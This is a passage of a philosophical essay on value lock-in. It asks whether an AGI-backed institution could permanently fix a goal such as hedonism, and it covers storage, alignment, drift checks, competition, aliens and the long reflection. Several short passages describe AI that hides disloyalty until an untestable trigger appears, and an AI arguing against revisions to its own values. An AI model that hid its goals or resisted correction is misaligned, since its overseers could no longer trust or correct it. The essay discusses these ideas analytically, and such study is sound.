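Finnveden and colleagues don't claim that this list is complete. They argue that AGI could remove or greatly weaken each of these causes, so the short lives of past regimes are weak evidence about what will be possible later.

### Storing the goal

The easiest part of preserving a goal is keeping a record of it. The record could include whole minds, such as emulations of the founders' brains or AI systems that have spent years discussing difficult cases with the founders. A later generation could then ask an emulated founder a new question, or ask an AI that knows the founders' views extremely well.

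Such a record might take up a petabyte, or a million gigabytes, and computer memory is not perfectly reliable. In a discussion of the paper, Finnveden worked out what it would take to keep a petabyte intact for a billion years. He started from an error rate for ordinary memory of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day. At that rate, a single bit has only a 0.4% chance of surviving a billion years without flipping. The solution is to keep several copies of each bit and reset them all to the majority value once a day. The record is then damaged only if most copies of the same bit flip on the same day. If *p* is the daily error rate, the chance of this is about

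3*p*² with three copies, and 10*p*³ with five

Three copies of each bit would still leave roughly two million errors in the petabyte, while five would give a 99.99% chance of no errors. To guard against fires and earthquakes, the civilisation could keep the whole record at five sites. If each site has a 0.1% chance of being lost on any day, and engineers replace it within a day, there is a 99.96% chance that at least one is working at all times. Keeping five copies at each of five sites would take 25 times the original storage. By the same arithmetic, seven copies of each bit and six sites would be enough for a trillion years.

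These calculations assume that errors are independent and that someone keeps replacing the hardware. Keeping 25 copies of everything would take a lot of hardware, but keeping that many copies of a few crucial files takes little.

A hedonist's goal might take much less storage. If it fits on a page of about 24,000 bits, storing three copies of each bit leaves only about a 6 in a million chance of any error in a billion years. She would also have to store a mind that reads the page as its authors intended, because the page is useless without one, so a short goal reduces the total storage less than it seems to.

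### Staff who share the goal

Someone also has to act on the record. With AGI, the institution could give every essential job, from commanding the army to running the power stations, to AI systems that share its goal. It would then not depend on human officers, who might rebel, or on heirs, who might change the goal.

This assumes that people have solved the alignment problem, the still unsolved problem of building AI systems that reliably try to do what their makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think that lock-in requires solving only a fairly easy version of it. The systems would only need to be about as capable as humans. An already dominant institution could ban faster, less trustworthy systems, so it could use slow, expensive tests. And the systems' values would only have to be close enough to the founders'. For example, a system that enforces a ban on certain weapons could misjudge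 a few borderline cases and still do its job.

That last concession helps a hedonist less. Someone enforcing a ban rarely meets the borderline cases, whereas a maximiser seeks out extreme ones, where a slightly wrong idea of pleasure does the most damage. A civilisation that wants to maximise happiness therefore needs a more exact solution to alignment than one that only wants to prevent a few disasters.

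### Checking later systems against the original

A system that shares the goal today may not share it after ten thousand years of experience. Error correction protects a file from damage, but it doesn't stop a mind from changing as it learns. If AI systems resemble humans, their values will be spread across many habits and intuitions, and new experiences could shift those values.

An institution could respond by often wiping its systems' memories and returning them to a thoroughly tested state. For important decisions, it could start a fresh copy of the original system and ask it for a ruling. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

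Even a fresh copy has to learn enough about the present to understand the question, and what it learns could change its values. The institution could start several copies and give them the same facts in different orders. If their rulings depend on the order, something has gone wrong. It could also show the original system a fair summary of a more experienced system's goals and ask whether those goals break any rule it treats as absolute. Voting can protect against random drift. If each of five systems has an independent 1% chance of being corrupted, the chance that at least three are corrupted is about 1 in 100,000.

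A disloyal system might behave well in every test and misbehave only when it receives an input that the testers can't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising systems whenever such an input appears, and using tools that read their internal states to look for disloyal intentions. They think an institution willing to pay for it could probably develop AGI that is transparent enough for these tools to work, but they say they are quite uncertain.

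### When every copy makes the same mistake

None of these checks helps much if all the systems share the same flaw. A commenter on the paper imagined a civilisation that has locked in hedonistic utilitarianism. One of its AI systems finds an argument that a new design of hedonium would yield twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but every mind in the civilisation has the same weakness in reasoning, so they all accept it and vote for the new design. The civilisation then fills its galaxies with something that isn't hedonium.

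The civilisation could try to prevent this by locking in a specific design of hedonium instead of hedonism in general, but that design might be flawed or much less efficient than later ones. Finnveden and colleagues replied that a civilisation could repeat its reasoning under many different conditions and have many different minds review each argument. Their best guess was that competent civilisations aiming for correct answers would probably find them, at least where a correct answer is well defined. They were more pessimistic about civilisations that are strongly attached to their current views, which presumably include any that have made their goal permanent.

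Scientific discoveries can also undermine a goal by showing that the world doesn't contain quite the things the goal refers to. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning objects released a substance called phlogiston. If they had built a machine to collect as much phlogiston as possible, the discovery of oxygen would have left it without a clear task, even if its instructions had survived intact. In 2011, Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis.

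Pleasure is less likely than phlogiston was to turn out not to exist, but scientists might discover that what we call pleasure is four different processes, only two of which occur in any given happy person. The written goal "maximise pleasure" wouldn't specify which of the four to produce. The institution could ask its stored founders, but they would be making a new decision, and they might disagree about it even if they had agreed about everything else.

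The most drastic solution is to stop the discoveries by forbidding an institution's systems to do philosophy, and perhaps most science. Finnveden and colleagues point out that even an incoherent set of values could survive this way. When a commenter asked how such a ban would work in practice, the reply was that most systems would just do their jobs, a few would work on technology, and none would do anything that looked like ethics, but that this seemed like a bad idea. The commenter doubted that technology and philosophy are so easy to separate, since people often have to answer philosophical questions to use a new technology safely. The commenter also thought that feasibility was the wrong test, because if the only way to preserve a goal sacrifices 99% of the value the universe could have had, that loss matters more than whether the goal can be preserved.

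However, the ban may be hard to avoid. Finnveden and colleagues allow that institutions that keep thinking about ethics might all end up with similar values, perhaps because there are objective moral facts to discover. If so, a hedonist institution could let its philosophers continue their work and still keep its goal only if moral inquiry leads to hedonism. Someone whose confidence in hedonism is between 10% and 40% should then expect the philosophers to abandon it.

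### A world without rivals

The other large assumption is that the institution faces no serious rival. Finnveden and colleagues imagine an institution with uncontested military and economic power, such as a world government that most major powers have agreed to set up. It would also have to want to keep that power.

An institution in this position could assign an AI system to watch each person. Renting hardware with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022, so watching one person constantly would have cost nearly $90,000 a year. The price of computing has fallen by a factor of at least six every decade, and AGI would probably make society much richer. Less surveillance might be enough, since the institution would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. It might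 not have to control what people say, because they couldn't overthrow it whatever they believed.

To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, an institution must keep its total risk of failure to about 1 in 10 million a year. Toby Ord has estimated the risk that a natural disaster will end human civilisation this century at about 1 in 10,000, or 1 in a million a year, which is already ten times too high. But most of the danger from asteroids and large volcanic eruptions comes from dust that blocks the sun and kills crops. AI systems running on nuclear power could survive that, and they don't catch diseases. Over much longer periods, the institution could spread to other stars before the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable.

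Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and about keeping out rivals on Earth solid, and the arguments about alignment and drift somewhat less certain. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't rule out every source of drift. They are especially confident that stability could last for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could achieve that by ceasing to change at all. Leaving aside aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. These judgements concern what a dominant institution with aligned AI could do, and are little evidence of how likely such an institution is to exist.

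### How the world might get there

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes several other developments that could make values last. One is immortality. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, none of whom would ever have died. People who accept death could still preserve their values by designing their successors. MacAskill thinks the subjects of a future dictatorship would probably support it sincerely, because they would have been designed to. Democracies could also entrench their current morality by giving it to every new mind. Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, designing each new generation to share current values could end it.

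People may also learn to edit their own beliefs and desires. A religious believer could make her faith immune to evidence and add a desire never to undo the change. A committed hedonist could do the same with her hedonism.

Other developments would reduce disruption from outside. Once a civilisation has invented nearly everything it can, new technology will no longer upset its plans. If power is highly concentrated, the people who hold it won't face competitors or have to answer critics. And if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely.

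*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives two reasons to expect defenders to have the advantage in interstellar war. Attacking over such distances takes a lot of resources, and a cloud of dust around a star would almost certainly destroy anything approaching at close to the speed of light. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that they know of no standard discussion of the question, and popular stories about interstellar war usually favour the attacker. The first settlers could also move quickly. Accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun emits in a minute.

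A regime wouldn't need all of this technology at the start. A world government that could keep itself in power for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, then use those twenty to find a way to last forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks a regime may already be able to reach it.

His estimate of the overall effect is that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. He thinks most of the fall will come from things other than human extinction or AI systems disempowering humanity. This is a personal judgement, for which he gives no calculation. A simple case shows what it would mean. If the future will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances, the variance is

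100² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2,500

If events this century make one of the two outcomes 79% likely, the variance falls by a third, to about 1,660. An observer in 2100 would know much more about the long-run future than we do, but would still see about a one in five chance of the other outcome. MacAskill's estimate could therefore be correct even if nobody succeeds in fixing a single goal and many different values survive.

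### Competition and cultural evolution

The economist Robin Hanson is much more sceptical. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that immortality doesn't keep values stable. Cities, firms and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age either, but it consistently degrades. Hanson also sees good reasons to doubt that an AGI would keep its values in a separate module, unaffected by everything else it learns.

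Finnveden and colleagues can accept most of this, because they rely on resets and checks as well as on immortality. The comparison with software is a bigger problem for them, because old programs usually stop working when the systems around them change, even if their files don't. An institution that had halted progress could keep its old systems running in their old surroundings, but one that was still expanding and inventing would have to rewrite its tools repeatedly, and each new version could introduce a mistake.

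Hanson also doubts that any one power will take over the world. He thinks only one of MacAskill's scenarios comes close, which is Bostrom's, where a single AI system quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a modest lead could be enough if growth keeps accelerating. In their toy example, two economies both grow as *e*^(*t*²), but one is one unit of time ahead. The leader is about 20 times as large as the follower when the follower is at *t* = 1, and about 150 times as large when the follower is at *t* = 2. A small lead grows into dominance like this only if growth accelerates in this way, which is a large part of what Hanson disputes.

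If nobody takes over, values will have to survive competition between many groups, which Hanson expects could eventually make the fittest values the most common. Happiness has no special advantage in this competition. A civilisation that turned its resources into hedonium while its neighbours built warships would soon lose those resources. It could instead build warships too and delay making hedonium until the competition was over, but its successors would have to keep happiness as their goal until then.

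Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, lists lock-in as one of the two weakest parts of his case in *Weak point in "most important century"*. He says that his original discussion of it was "pretty hand-wavy", and that most of his argument survives without lock-in. He thinks technology could remove most causes of instability, including death, natural disasters and governments' limited ability to see what is going on. He considers competition between societies the cause least likely to disappear, since governments with advanced technology could still attack each other.

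Karnofsky gives three ways competition might disappear. The first country to automate research could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead in a few months. The major powers could agree to divide the galaxy and leave each other alone. Or settlements in space might be too hard to attack. If none of these happens, he thinks competition could still have a predictable result, a galaxy populated by the most aggressive and hard-working minds, which might do little except strive for resources. For a hedonist, this might be worse than unpredictability, because the future would be stable but have the wrong goal.

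He also notes that a society that avoids lock-in has to go on avoiding it, while one that chooses it may never get another chance to decide. If an open society had a 1% chance of locking in each century, it would have a 37% chance of still being open after 10,000 years, and less than a 1% chance after 50,000. As long as locked-in societies do stay that way, this is a good reason to expect some kind of lock-in eventually, but not to expect that the goal will be happiness.

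### Distant colonies and aliens

A message takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, and billions of years to reach most other galaxies. Colonies therefore couldn't ask a central authority to settle difficult questions, and each would need its own copy of the goal and its own means of checking for drift. Finnveden and colleagues think this is manageable. They argue that an expedition that leaves with stable values would have no reason to change them just because it is far away, and that colonies that later meet could settle any differences by a procedure written in advance.

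A few failures would hardly matter to a hedonist with a linear view. If one in a million of a civilisation's 20 billion galaxies drifted from the goal, it would lose 20,000 galaxies but only a millionth of the total value. But a galaxy that stopped making hedonium would have more resources to spend on conquest, so whether drift stays local depends on the same uncertain advantage for defenders.

An institution might still lose to aliens, who could be stronger than our descendants when they meet. Hanson expects such competition in roughly a billion years, and concludes that permanent lock-in isn't a real possibility. Finnveden and colleagues agree that aliens are the most likely thing to upset a stable civilisation, but reply that the first encounter is probably billions of years away, so a goal could easily last for millions. About 150 billion years from now, the expansion of space will have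 put all but a few dozen of the nearest galaxies out of reach. An institution that controlled its own cluster by then would never meet an outsider again. To last for trillions of years, it would first have to survive until then.

### Bliss needs guardians

A hedonistic goal is in some ways easier to preserve than most. A civilisation devoted to democracy or flourishing needs people who keep making choices, and those people might choose to change the goal. Hedonium has no culture to pass on and can't rebel. Once the conversion was complete, little would be left to invent, so the institution could stop nearly all research, which would also end much of the learning that might cause its goal to drift. Hedonists with linear views also have an unusually strong motive to preserve their goal. Most of the value they hope for lies in distant galaxies and the far future, so they would lose nearly all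 of it if their successors changed their minds.

Hedonium can't repair a power supply or notice an approaching fleet. Pearce remarks that undifferentiated bliss can't look after itself, and no advance in technology would change that. Guardians would have to do all the work that Finnveden and colleagues assign to loyal AI systems, and stay committed to the goal without sharing in the bliss.

The guardians would use resources that could otherwise produce pleasure. Suppose the hedonium has a 90% chance of surviving if the guardians get 1% of all resources, a 99% chance if they get 5%, and a 99.9% chance if they get 20%. Multiplying the share left for hedonium by its chance of survival gives 0.89, 0.94 and 0.80, so 5% is the best of the three. Protection takes a small share of resources in this made-up example, but it would take a large share if rivals were strong.

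Choosing the guardians would be harder than providing the resources for them. Human hedonists might be poor candidates, because each might care about its own happiness in particular. Finnveden and colleagues note that this could bring emulated copies of a human brain into conflict. It would also give a guardian an obvious reason to stop guarding and join in the greatest pleasure physically possible, which would be all around it. The guardians would therefore have to care about pleasure regardless of who feels it.

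The guardians would also have to notice their own mistakes without help from those they protect. Citizens of a free society can complain if its guardians drift from their goal, even if nobody listens, but hedonium would never complain. The guardians could gradually replace it with something that felt nothing, and no one would be able to object. The outcome would depend entirely on the checks against the original goal, and on that goal being right.

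It isn't clear whether the guardians should have feelings. If they have none, they will know about pleasure only from a stored definition. Sinhababu holds that people learn that pleasure is good by attending to their own, so these guardians would have to take the purpose of their work on trust. If they do have feelings, constant resets, interrogations and simulated emergencies might make them miserable. Finnveden and colleagues warn that treating minds this way could raise severe ethical problems, though they think it may be possible to design minds that such treatment wouldn't harm. A hedonist would have to subtract any suffering from the total happiness.

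Guardians with what Pearce calls gradients of bliss, whose moods ranged from good to wonderful, could respond to danger and still enjoy their lives. This resembles the compromise Pearce described to Raal, in which a thinking civilisation exists within a vast expanse of hedonium. But these guardians would have their own thoughts and projects, and probably friends. After a few million years of looking after hedonium, they might decide that it would be better to use a galaxy for lives like their own.

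## Should any single goal be made permanent?

If the guardians of a galaxy of hedonium decided to use it for lives like their own, a committed hedonist would call that a disaster, while someone who believes in flourishing would call it an overdue correction. A permanent goal prevents both mistakes and corrections. Accepting premise 5, that fixing the goal is better than leaving the question open, therefore means betting that later changes would mostly be mistakes.

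### Reasons to fix a goal

Competition might gradually eliminate everything people value. In a 2004 essay on the future of human evolution, Bostrom imagined minds that can copy themselves and rewrite their own motives. Minds that spend some of their resources on love, art or fun will leave fewer copies than minds that only work. Suppose two such populations start at the same size, and the workers grow by 2% a year while the others grow by 1.8%. After a thousand years the workers outnumber the others seven to one, and after two thousand years fifty to one. The eventual winners might not even be conscious, if the work turns out not to require consciousness.

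Something similar may have happened with farming. Early farmers were often shorter and sicker than the foragers around them, but farming fed more people per acre, so it spread anyway. Bostrom thought that only a "singleton", a world order with a single highest decision-making agency, could reliably stop such a process. But that is an argument for a lasting limit on competition, such as a treaty against unlimited copying, which would protect art and fun without committing the future to a single goal.

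A second reason for haste is that someone else may be about to make a worse goal permanent. If the only alternative is a regime that will devote the galaxy to glorifying its founder, a hedonist has good reason to act first, even if she would have preferred a long debate. But her rivals can reason the same way about her. The people who get the chance are also unlikely to be thoughtful hedonists. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill said that any single actor probably has the wrong moral conception, even after reflection. He said that people who reach absolute power tend to be worse than average, and that they reflect less once nobody around them is an equal. A rule that let someone make a goal permanent in an emergency would mostly serve such people, and they would also be the ones to declare the emergency.

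Open debate can go wrong too. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that values could drift until they are worthless, and that biased training of AI advisers could lead decision-makers to convenient beliefs, such as that digital minds are mere tools. MacAskill told Wiblin that he expects people to hand over more of their decisions to AI systems, whose dispositions a handful of people at a few companies now choose. If everyone in a debate consults the same adviser, they may all agree for reasons unrelated to the truth. A hedonist might want to settle the matter before that happens, but whoever writes down the permanent goal will probably have consulted the same adviser.

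### Reasons to leave it open

People have often been confident about morality and badly wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most people since the invention of farming have lived in a moral catastrophe, in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishment and rigid castes. These practices came from prevailing moral beliefs and weren't forced on anyone by poverty. Often even the victims couldn't easily see that these practices were wrong.

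Many people think a catastrophe is under way, but they disagree about what it is. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, over a hundred times the number of homicides. Cosmopolitans point to the millions of children who die of preventable diseases, and most religions hold that the majority of humanity follows the wrong faith or none. Suppose ten movements propose mutually incompatible permanent goals, and each is 90% sure that its own is right. At most one can be right, so their average chance of being right is at most 10%. A hedonist in one of these movements needs a reason to think that her confidence is better founded than the others'.

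In the 1780s, Jeremy Bentham held that the suffering of animals matters and that the law should not punish sex between men, though almost nobody agreed with him. Utilitarianism deserves some extra credence because it led him to the right answers so early. But he could argue for these reforms only because nobody had made the prevailing morality of his time permanent.

Moral theories are also still improving, or at least still changing. The modern study of how to value populations is only about fifty years old. MacAskill described to Wiblin a "saturation view" he is developing, in which diversity matters in itself and further copies of the same kind of life add less and less value. This view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion and fanaticism, but it also limits how much additional suffering of a familiar kind can matter, and it may well be wrong. A civilisation that had permanently adopted the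 total view in 2025 could not switch to it even if it were right.

Isaiah Berlin would have rejected the idea of a final goal. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* and in later essays, he argued that liberty, equality, justice and mercy are all genuine values, that they conflict, and that there is no common unit for measuring how much of one makes up for losing another. No society could therefore fully realise all of them, even in principle. Berlin also thought that belief in a perfect final arrangement was dangerous, because people who think they can achieve one will accept almost any sacrifice to do so.

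A hedonist can fairly say that Berlin has simply denied premise 1. Berlin's view is almost as awkward for people who want to wait, because if there is no single right balance between values, more thinking won't find it. His view also differs from an objective list that gives each good a weight, since the weights are the common unit he said we lack. If Berlin was right, each generation has to strike its own balance, but a permanent goal would set one balance for all of them.

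Thomas Jefferson thought that no generation has the right to bind later ones. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) quotes his letter to James Madison, in which he wrote that the earth belongs to the living and that every constitution and law expires after 19 years. Jefferson used mortality tables to calculate that about half the adults alive at any moment would die within that time. Madison replied that each generation inherits benefits as well as burdens from the last, and that a government that kept expiring would be unstable and breed factions.

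Both men assumed that lawmakers die. If a regime's founders can live indefinitely, they will always be among the living, and Jefferson's mortality tables can't be used to set a date when later arrivals may start again. A hedonist might answer, correctly, that nobody in a galaxy of hedonium will ever complain about being bound, but creating such a galaxy would prevent later generations from existing, which hardly respects them.

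### A simple model

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose that hedonism is true with probability *p*, and that a civilisation permanently devoted to the wrong goal achieves almost nothing. If it fixes happiness as its goal now, it can expect to achieve a fraction *p* of the best possible future. If it waits, it ends up with the right goal with probability *q*. All the losses on the way, including extinction, conquest and plain confusion, are already part of *q*. So fixing hedonism is better only if

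*p* > *q*

Suppose *p* is 0.3, which is within the range that the arguments for hedonism seem to support. If the civilisation has a 0.8 chance of still being free to choose when it has finished thinking, and a 0.5 chance of then choosing correctly, *q* is 0.4 and waiting is better. Severe competition might reduce the chance of still being free to 0.4. Then *q* would fall to 0.2, and fixing hedonism would be better.

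The second result is weaker than it looks because the civilisation also has to define pleasure correctly and preserve the definition. If it has a 0.5 chance of doing both, fixing the goal is worth only 0.15, and waiting is better even under severe competition. Rivals strong enough to end the civilisation's freedom would also threaten its permanent goal. Fixing the goal therefore helps against them only if the civilisation also defeats them, and once it has done that, it can wait instead.

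Waiting doesn't have to mean doing nothing, either. A civilisation could pursue happiness for now and stay free to change its mind. Let *d* be the chance that it later abandons hedonism if hedonism is true, and *r* the chance that it later finds the right goal if hedonism is false. Its chance of ending up right is then

*q* = *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*r*

and permanence is better only if *pd* is greater than (1 − *p*)*r*. At *p* = 0.3, the civilisation would have to be more than 2⅓ times as likely to abandon a true theory as to correct a false one. Someone with *p* = 0.7 needs a ratio of only about 0.43. People who disagree about premise 5 may therefore disagree less about hedonism than about whether later generations will be wiser than this one.

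### Putting moral theories on one scale

The model's harshest assumption is that a wrong goal is worth almost nothing. But some goals do reasonably well on several theories. On the illustrative scores given earlier, gradients of bliss achieve 8.5% of the best result on hedonism, 95% on the objective list and 100% on the hybrid view. Someone with 30% credence in hedonism and 35% in each of the others would expect them to achieve 71% of the best result, well above the 40% she might expect from waiting.

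This argument for making Pearce's proposal permanent is weaker than it looks, because those scores compare only three futures. Adding one that is much better on the hybrid view would sharply lower the proposal's average. The average also assumes that a full score matters equally on every theory, and changing that assumption can reverse the ranking of the options. The table below gives in full the example from Moorhouse and MacAskill in which common-sense utopia averaged about 0.53 across three equally likely views.

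| Outcome | Value has no limits | Value has an upper and a lower limit | Value has only an upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

Suppose a cautious policy has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious policy has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future. With the figures in the table, the cautious policy also averages 0.53, while the ambitious one averages about −333, which is far worse than extinction.

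But the view with no limits and the view with only an upper limit seem to agree about how bad suffering is, so perhaps the worst future should score −10,000 on both, which means multiplying the whole first column by 10,000. The cautious policy then averages about 167 and the ambitious one about 1,667. Under a third method, which gives each view the same spread of values across possible futures, the cautious policy scores slightly higher than the ambitious one.

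Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer methods that give more influence to views on which value has no upper limit. These methods would favour ambitious goals in general but not hedonism in particular, because someone who values knowledge and friendship can also believe that more is always better. A civilisation that makes one goal permanent has to decide how likely each moral theory is and how to compare the theories, and nobody knows how to compare them.

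### What waiting costs

For a classical utilitarian, delay in settling space seems to lose an enormous amount of value. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated the loss from delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own and contains about 10¹³ stars. If computers around each star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human mind needs 10¹⁷, the supercluster could run 10³⁸ minds at once. A century's delay therefore loses about 10³⁸ potential lives, or 10²⁹ every second. Even with only ten billion biological humans around each star, the loss is over ten trillion potential lives a second.

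Despite these numbers, Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters much more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so any delay we could realistically cause would lose only a tiny fraction of the total. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By existential risk he meant extinction or anything that permanently and drastically curtails our potential, which would include making the wrong goal permanent.

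The expansion of the universe also carries galaxies out of reach while we wait, but slowly. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, estimates the loss at about one part in five billion a year. If civilisation spent 10,000 years thinking, it would lose one part in 500,000 of its potential, which would reduce a *q* of 0.4 to 0.3999992. At Ord's rate, raising *q* from 0.40 to 0.41 would justify waiting up to about 120 million years.

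People alive today can't wait that long, and about 170,000 of them die every day. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, looks at delay from their point of view. He supposes that superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. Launching it immediately would raise their life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years or so. When Bostrom allows for safety research that reduces the risk over time, the best delay is usually a few years at most.

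This argument is about when to build superintelligence, and it leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work. It gives no reason to rush the choice of a final goal, because doctors can cure Alzheimer's disease and farmers can stop keeping animals in misery before anyone decides how to use distant galaxies. The two decisions are linked only if whoever builds superintelligence first also decides what everyone will value afterwards, and that possibility is a reason to keep them separate.

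### How long to think

MacAskill and Ord have proposed a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from calamity and debates what the best society would be. MacAskill says in his 2022 book that it would be worth spending many centuries on this before locking in values or spreading across the stars (quoted in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*).

The best length of reflection depends on how dangerous it is to wait. Suppose a civilisation would have a 30% chance of choosing the right goal today, and that this chance rises towards 80%, closing half of the remaining gap every 500 years. Suppose also that each century carries some risk of a disaster or coup that ends the reflection for good.

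| Risk per century | Best time to choose | Chance of ending with the right goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | After about 1,600 years | 63% |
| 10% | After about 270 years | 34% |
| 25% | Immediately | 30% |

If the risk is 10% a century, nearly three centuries of philosophy barely improve the odds, while reducing the risk to 1% almost doubles them. The first task of a long reflection would therefore be to reduce the risk, and the moral debate could come afterwards.

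MacAskill has since put forward a broader idea, of which the long reflection could be one form. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) uses the word viatopia for an intermediate stage in which a society is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. He compares a society aiming for viatopia to a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life but can tell that a good education will help.

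MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians since Plato have described an ideal society and aimed for it, but later generations have usually found the results appalling. Others would rather fix the most urgent problems one at a time, an approach Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering. MacAskill likes its modesty but thinks it gives too little guidance when many enormous problems arrive at once, as he expects with superintelligence. For example, it can't help us decide whether to speed up AI for the sake of medicine or slow it down for the sake of wisdom.

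A viatopia would have things that are useful whatever a society is aiming for, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. It would also need ways of keeping many futures possible and letting better arguments win over time. MacAskill calls the list provisional. Viatopia is compatible with hedonism, since a civilisation with all these features could still choose hedonium in the end.

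### Rules that keep the question open

MacAskill's list includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the other items. Keeping options open therefore requires some lasting rules. In his book, MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox, because we need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

Robin Hanson warns that a central power strong enough to protect a long reflection and restrain competition between nations could also make its own values permanent, a risk he thinks MacAskill overlooks. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such a power than under open competition. He suspects that many people want such a power because they believe they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose under competition. He also doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much in the past.

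In the interview with Wiblin, MacAskill proposes fixing a process and leaving the outcome open, as the convention that wrote the US Constitution tried to do. The distinction is useful, but no process is neutral. If changing course requires unanimity, the status quo has an advantage. If every digital mind gets a vote, the side that copies itself fastest wins. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that digital minds with full rights could soon form a large majority. They add that on some views this would mean losing almost everything worthwhile, but that denying digital minds rights could be just as serious a mistake.

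A rule about process still forbids much less than a permanent goal does. It can also include a procedure for amending it, but a goal that could be replaced would not be permanent. Hanson's worry is about who enforces the rule, so it applies at least as strongly to a power that enforces hedonism.

The opposite worry is that an open society would never choose anything. A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested that this would be fine, and that perhaps a society should aim for viatopia "all the way down". A viatopia might not be wise enough to recognise that its grand final vision is a narrow dead end. But the longer a society waits, the more likely it is to lose its openness at some point, as Karnofsky pointed out, and in the illustration above, it would learn almost nothing from further thought after 5,000 years.

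This is less of a problem if a society can use its resources while it debates. It could fill nearby star systems with happy people and leave the rest untouched. On most views, it would be good for those people to exist whatever their descendants decided. But a hedonist who thinks value grows in proportion to total happiness would see nearly all the possible value as lost if the distant galaxies stayed empty for ever, so she would eventually want a decision.

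Another reader objected to MacAskill's use of "we", arguing that most people are unwilling or unable to have such a discussion. The reader added that even enlightened people agree on almost nothing important, so hoping for a useful consensus is itself utopian. If that is right, a reflection might end in a bargain between groups that still disagree.

### Commitments with an end date

A society can act firmly without making its decisions permanent. In Forethought's 2025 essay on practical steps, MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire after a set period, perhaps 20 years, unless people renew them. The period could also be measured in "subjective" time, ending once computers have done a certain amount of work. That would suit a society of fast digital minds, which might get through several centuries' worth of debate in a few months.

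Intelsat, the project that built the first global network of communications satellites, started this way. Its members signed interim agreements and began negotiating definitive ones after five years, which took effect four years later. Other countries had been wary of a project led by the United States, and the temporary terms helped bring them in. MacAskill would use the same approach for questions we don't yet have the wisdom to answer, including what rights AI systems should have and who may use the resources of space. He cautions that he hasn't examined his proposals in depth and that some may do harm.

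Giving a goal an expiry date achieves little if the law permits irreversible acts before then. If a civilisation adopted hedonism for 20 years and spent them launching probes that turn every star they reach into hedonium, the vote on renewal would come too late. A temporary goal therefore has to exclude the projects that make hedonism distinctive, at least on a cosmic scale. MacAskill suggests new space treaties that would make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, which would help prevent such projects.

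The vote on renewal also has to be genuine. Leaders who control the army can renew their own mandate as often as they like, and a society that designs its new citizens to approve of its goal will always have a majority for keeping it. The founders could reduce the second danger by excluding anyone created during the term from the first renewal vote, though that would be unfair to the new citizens if they turned out to be people with interests of their own.

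### What AI companies write down

AI companies have begun to write documents describing the character they want their systems to have, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude. MacAskill thinks the choice of character matters partly because AI systems could eventually make up most of the world's workforce, and partly because it could set a precedent for superintelligence. He told Wiblin that writing such a constitution would in that case be "like writing instructions to god".

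Wiblin raised the worry that people might welcome an AI that nudges them towards values they share, but find the same behaviour disturbing in an AI with different values. MacAskill prefers something between pure obedience and the promotion of one moral view. He would give AI systems broad, uncontroversial concern for others and have them help people reflect on their own values. That would rule out an AI that pushes its users towards or away from hedonism. He also thinks that an AI system would be less likely to be loyal to a single head of state if several countries wrote its constitution together.

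A company can rewrite its document before it trains the next model, so publishing one doesn't make any values permanent. Rewriting could become harder once AI systems help train their successors and advise the people who decide on the changes. A system that had learned to care about happiness above everything else would have a reason to argue against any revision that gave happiness less weight, and it might be more persuasive than any other adviser.

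## Dividing the cosmos between hedonists and others

A single permanent goal would determine how every galaxy is used. Hedonists and people who value flourishing could instead divide the galaxies, with hedonium in some and free societies in others. A free society seems to need so little of the universe that hedonists could perhaps take nearly all of it without anyone minding.

### Where to draw the line

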